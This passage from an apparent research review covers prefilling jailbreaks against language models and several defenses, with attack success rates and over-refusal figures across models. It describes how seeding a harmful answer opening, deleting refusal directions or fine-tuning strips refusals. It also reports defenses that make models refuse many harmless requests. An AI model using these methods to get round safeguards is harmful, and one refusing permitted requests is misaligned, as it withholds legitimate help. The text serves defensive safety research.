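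Lyu and colleagues tested whether harmful text also weakens refusal when it appears after the start of an answer. They let an answer begin with a genuine refusal, cut it off at a random point, and inserted a short piece of a harmful answer. With 25 inserted tokens, a Llama 2 chat model that had received further ordinary safety training continued harmfully in 76.6% of cases, compared with 75.3% for a 25-token prefill at the start. In a version trained to recover from harmful openings, the ordinary prefill worked in only 3.8% of cases, but the inserted text still worked in 18.4%.

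These results show that a refusal at the start does not ensure that the rest of the answer is safe, and that learning to recover at one point in an answer carries over only partly to another. They don't contradict Qi and colleagues' finding that training has little effect on later predictions.

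## What defends against it, and who can apply the defense?

In a priming attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, so the available defenses depend on who controls the computer that runs the model. A company that hosts a model can refuse supplied openings, or accept them and monitor what the model writes next. A developer that releases the weights for download gives up both options and can only try to train the model to recover from a bad start.

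### Reserving the assistant turn

A host's simplest defense is to let only the model write in the assistant turn, but not every host does this.

Anthropic once recommended prefills to its customers. *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, its documentation from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, suggested opening the answer with a brace to get output in the JSON data format, or with a character's name to keep Claude in a role. Claude Opus 4.6, launched on February 5, 2026, does not support prefills, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The announcement gave no reason. Safety is one possible motive, but customers also had less need of prefills by then. A week earlier, Anthropic had moved structured outputs, a feature that makes answers follow a set format, out of beta for several of its models.

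The change did not cover every Claude model, since Haiku 4.5 still accepted prefills when Brůna and colleagues tested it. A host that prevents users from writing in the assistant turn stops priming attacks on its own service, but users can still try jailbreaks in ordinary messages.

### Checking the answer partway through

A host that wants to keep accepting prefills can check the answer while the model writes it. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that a model often refuses again when the assistant header reappears after a partial answer. Their defense, Any-Depth Alignment, builds on this finding and has a "rethinking" version and a probe version.

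In the rethinking version, the host makes a temporary copy of the conversation at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and adds the header to the copy. The model continues the copy for up to 20 tokens. If the continuation contains a refusal, the host shows it to the user and stops the original answer. Otherwise, the host discards the copy and the model continues the original answer. This method requires no training, but it works less well on models with weak safety training, which may not refuse even at a fresh header.

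In the probe version, the host runs the header through the model once without generating extra text, and a linear probe classifies the resulting hidden state as harmful or harmless. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues trained their probes on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations. Each check took about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length, while a separate guard model took nearly half a second on a 10,000-token answer.

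They tested both versions on Google's Gemma 2 9B with 500-token harmful prefills. Without a defense, the model refused at most 1.3% of requests on any of four test sets. The rethinking version raised this to between 79% and 94%, and the probe version to at least 99.7%. But IBM's Granite Guardian, an ordinary guard model that reads the request and the answer, also blocked between 95.6% and 99.6%. In this test, the probe's main advantage over a good guard model was therefore speed. Any filter also has much more to detect in a 500-token harmful prefill than it has at first with a short agreeing opening.

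### Strengthening the refusal signal

*J-Anchor*, by Yang, Zhao and Li, is both a study of fading refusal signals and a defense. It changes the model's hidden states so that the model itself returns to refusing. The attacker writes the prefill but not the template tokens before it, so the hidden states at the token that names the assistant show how the model reacted to the request before the attack began. The defense makes use of this.

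The host reads two scores there, one for refusal words and one for words such as "dangerous". Each score is the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless requests. If both scores are low, the host leaves the answer alone. Otherwise it sets a target for the refusal signal,

target = ρ × max(refusal score, harmfulness score),

where ρ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. At each token of the prefill, the host compares the current refusal score with the target and adds whatever is missing to the hidden states. Once the model is writing for itself, the host steps in only when the refusal score falls below its original level. The full method does this separately for several refusal directions at many layers.

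Suppose a request scores 1 for refusal and 2 for harmfulness, and ρ is 3. The target refusal score is then 6. If the refusal score has dropped to 0.5 partway through the prefill, the host adds 5.5 standard deviations. The target is well above the refusal score before the attack, although Yang, Zhao and Li call this restoration.

In tests across three models and three test sets, J-Anchor cut the attack success rate of a short fixed opening from 54.1–89.0% to at most 3.8%, and that of a 500-token prefill from 83.0–94.0% to at most 2.5%. It was less effective on a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, where 11.5% of long prefills still succeeded on one test set.

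Yang, Zhao and Li also retested Any-Depth Alignment. The attack columns below give the ASR on the 313 requests in the StrongREJECT test set. The last two columns give over-refusal, measured as the share of 250 harmless requests that each of two judge models classified as refused. These requests come from XSTest, a benchmark of safe questions that resemble harmful ones. All figures are percentages.

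| Model and defense | Short opening | 500-token prefill | Over-refusal (WildGuard) | Over-refusal (DeepSeek-Flash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no defense | 65.2 | 90.4 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| Rethinking version | 1.0 | 6.4 | 40.8 | 11.6 |
| Probe version | 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| J-Anchor | 1.0 | 0.3 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, no defense | 82.7 | 92.3 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| Rethinking version | 0.0 | 0.3 | 37.6 | 18.8 |
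| Probe version | 4.8 | 8.9 | 60.4 | 12.8 |
| J-Anchor | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no defense | 77.3 | 91.7 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Rethinking version | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.0 | 20.4 |
| Probe version | 0.0 | 1.3 | 40.8 | 4.8 |
| J-Anchor | 0.3 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 6.8 |

The 60.4% over-refusal for the probe version on Gemma 4 and the 0.4% that Zhang, Estornell and colleagues reported on XSTest were measured differently, so they do not necessarily conflict. The 60.4% counts every refusal, including those Gemma 4 would have made without the defense. The 0.4% comes from Gemma 2 9B and counts only the requests that the probe flagged, leaving out the 14.0% that Gemma 2 refused without any defense. Yang, Zhao and Li also had to train their own probes for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, since no released probes existed for those models. With a released probe on Llama 3.1, over-refusal rose by less than one percentage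 point.

The choice of judge matters even more. With DeepSeek-Flash as the judge, the probe version's over-refusal rate on Gemma 4 was 12.8%, lower than J-Anchor's. The gap between judges may come from answers that the probe cut off halfway. The probe seems to have interrupted some harmless answers, because scores on 100 school mathematics problems fell from 94% to 85% for Gemma 4 and from 94% to 86% for Qwen3.5. The retest is therefore a good reason to doubt that the probe's effect on harmless answers is always close to zero, but the 60.4% is not a reliable measure of that effect.

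J-Anchor's results also have weaknesses. Its success on Gemma 4 is weak evidence for the theory behind the method, since random directions worked almost as well there. On Qwen3.5, random directions left the ASR at 45.4% for the short opening and 59.1% for the long prefill, so the direction clearly mattered. A much simpler refusal direction, the average difference between hidden states for harmful and harmless requests, lowered the ASR to 4.5% or less on all three models in the table. Yang, Zhao and Li tuned the strength of this simpler version on the test sets, which somewhat inflates its results.

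J-Anchor was not tested against an attacker who knows about the defense and adapts to it. Such an attacker might keep J-Anchor from switching on by rewording the request to lower the two initial scores. The long prefills used to test Any-Depth Alignment came from a misaligned GPT model answering harmful requests, so they were not designed to get past a probe either.

### Examples placed before the request

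A host can also put example exchanges ahead of the user's request, which requires no change to the model's internals. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on nine open-weight models in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*. Examples of plain refusals did little to stop the attack. On AdvBench, supplying the first six tokens of the answer succeeded against Vicuna 7B on 92.5% of requests without the examples and 93.7% with them.

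Xue and colleagues then used examples in which the answer begins to comply but refuses after the word "however". In the film club's case, the answer would start to describe the last scene and continue, "However, I would rather not spoil the film." These examples show the model how to refuse after agreeing, which the attack makes difficult. They lowered the ASR to 15.0% on Vicuna 7B and from 86.7% to 0.2% on Falcon 7B, but only from 95.4% to 63.1% on Mistral 7B.

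The method was much less effective on SORRY-Bench, a test set that covers more topics, where Vicuna 7B's ASR fell only from 68.2% to 62.9%. It also weakened when the attacker added a second jailbreak to the user's message, which raised Vicuna 7B's ASR on another test set from 10% to between 72% and 78% despite the examples. Most of the models also began to refuse harmless requests, to a degree that Xue and colleagues consider serious, and larger models did no better.

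Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out all of these defenses, because none of them is part of the model file. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of their own method and recommend it for servers that the operator controls.

### Training the model to recover

The defense that follows most directly from the shallow account of alignment is to train the model to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. Qi and colleagues did this with what they call safety recovery examples, each made from a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They cut the harmful answer off after k tokens and trained the model to continue with the refusal. In the film club's version, the refusal would interrupt the sentence: "In the last scene the detective learns that the I'd rather not spoil the ending."

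They trained the Llama 2 7B chat model on 256 of these examples, mixed with harmless instructions x′ and the model's own original answers y′. Training minimized

0.2 × E[−log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)] + 0.8 × E[−log P(y′ | x′)].

The first term of the training objective rewards the model for refusing after a harmful start. It covers only the tokens of the refusal, so the model does not learn to produce the harmful start. The length of that start, k, was zero in half the cases, which gives an ordinary refusal, and a random number of tokens from 1 to 100 in the other half. The second term keeps the model's behavior on harmless requests close to what it was before.

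The training cut the attack success rate from 42.1% to 2.8% with five supplied tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with forty. It also cut the success rate of optimized suffixes on AdvBench from 65.6% to 19.0%. General usefulness seemed to fall only slightly. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to harmless instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate went from 51.8% to 49.5%.

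Qi and colleagues tested only prefills shorter than the longest harmful starts in the training data. In a later 500-token test by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, a version of Gemma 2 9B with the same kind of training refused only 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the test set. The gain was also easily lost. After 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions, the recovery-trained model's refusal rate with 100-token prefills fell from 90% to 10%, so a user who adapts the model for a harmless purpose could remove most of the protection without meaning to.

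The effect on harmless requests can be much larger than the AlpacaEval result suggests. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) applied recovery training to five models and gave them 50 harmless XSTest requests. Llama 3 8B answered 98% of these before the training and only 26% afterwards. Llama 2 7B went from 72% to 30%. Gemma 2 9B still answered all of them, but the training had done little to protect it from other jailbreaks. This problem could easily go undetected in a win rate on ordinary instructions, because few of them look dangerous.

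### Building in several routes to refusal

Coalson and Hong propose a different kind of training, which aims to keep a model refusing even when an attack has disabled some of its refusal mechanisms. Many models stop refusing when a single refusal direction is removed from their hidden states. Coalson and Hong therefore find such a direction, block it, and train the model to refuse without it. They then find the direction the model now uses, block both, and train again, and so on for ten rounds. A second part of the training objective keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

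The training data contain no prefills, so prefilling tests whether this redundancy helps against an attack the model was not trained on. With prefills of 5 to 25 tokens, the average ASR across five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. The ASR stayed at or below 5.5% on two Gemma models and Qwen2.5 14B, but remained between 83.5% and 87.5% on Llama 3 8B.

Llama 3 8B was also the model on which the method worked best against jailbreaks written in the user's message, with an average ASR of 0.5% over six attacks. Strong results against such jailbreaks are therefore not evidence that a model can resist a prefill. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need training on prefills. They describe an earlier method, DeepRefusal, that trains on prefills while blocking a refusal direction at random layers and tokens. Their prefill test compares their own method only with the untreated models,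 so it doesn't show which of the two methods works better against prefills.

### When the attacker can change the weights

Even if a model recovered perfectly from prefills, someone with its weights could still edit or fine-tune it to remove its refusals. The same is true of any defense that relies on refusal, but how easy the refusals are to remove depends partly on how the model was trained.

Coalson and Hong tested the editing route by removing a refusal direction from each model's hidden states. This raised the ASR of the original Llama 3 8B to 92% or 93%, depending on how they found the direction. On the version they had trained, the same procedure gave 0% or 17%. Recovery training did about as well on this model, with 2% or 16%. Training can defeat the simplest kind of editing, at least when the attacker removes one direction at a time.

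Fine-tuning is harder to defend against. Qi and colleagues found that their recovery-trained model was still vulnerable to training on harmful examples. Their other defense, which penalizes changes to the first few tokens, works well, but only if whoever runs the fine-tuning uses it. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could impose the penalty, but someone fine-tuning a model at home would have no reason to include it.

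The objection is strong if the goal is to stop a determined attacker who has downloaded the model, or anyone who gets an altered copy from that attacker. But recovery training protects hosted copies of the model where the host accepts prefills and does not let users alter the weights. It also helps when a model begins a harmful answer without a supplied opening. When Qi and colleagues varied the settings that control how a model picks tokens, the original Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 54.9% of requests, compared with 11.3% for the recovery-trained one.

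Developers could also leave dangerous material out of the training data. The other defenses in this section try to stop the model from giving harmful answers it is able to give. If the model never learned the relevant facts, a prefill might still make it comply, but the answer would tend to be vague or wrong, and removing its refusals would not help the attacker. Leaving out this material would not prevent harmful answers that need no special knowledge, such as abusive messages. An attacker could also fine-tune the model on the missing material, although someone who already has that material gains less from the model.

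The usual attack success rate would be a poor test of this approach, because a judge model may count a confident but wrong answer as a success. Testers would have to check whether the answers are correct.
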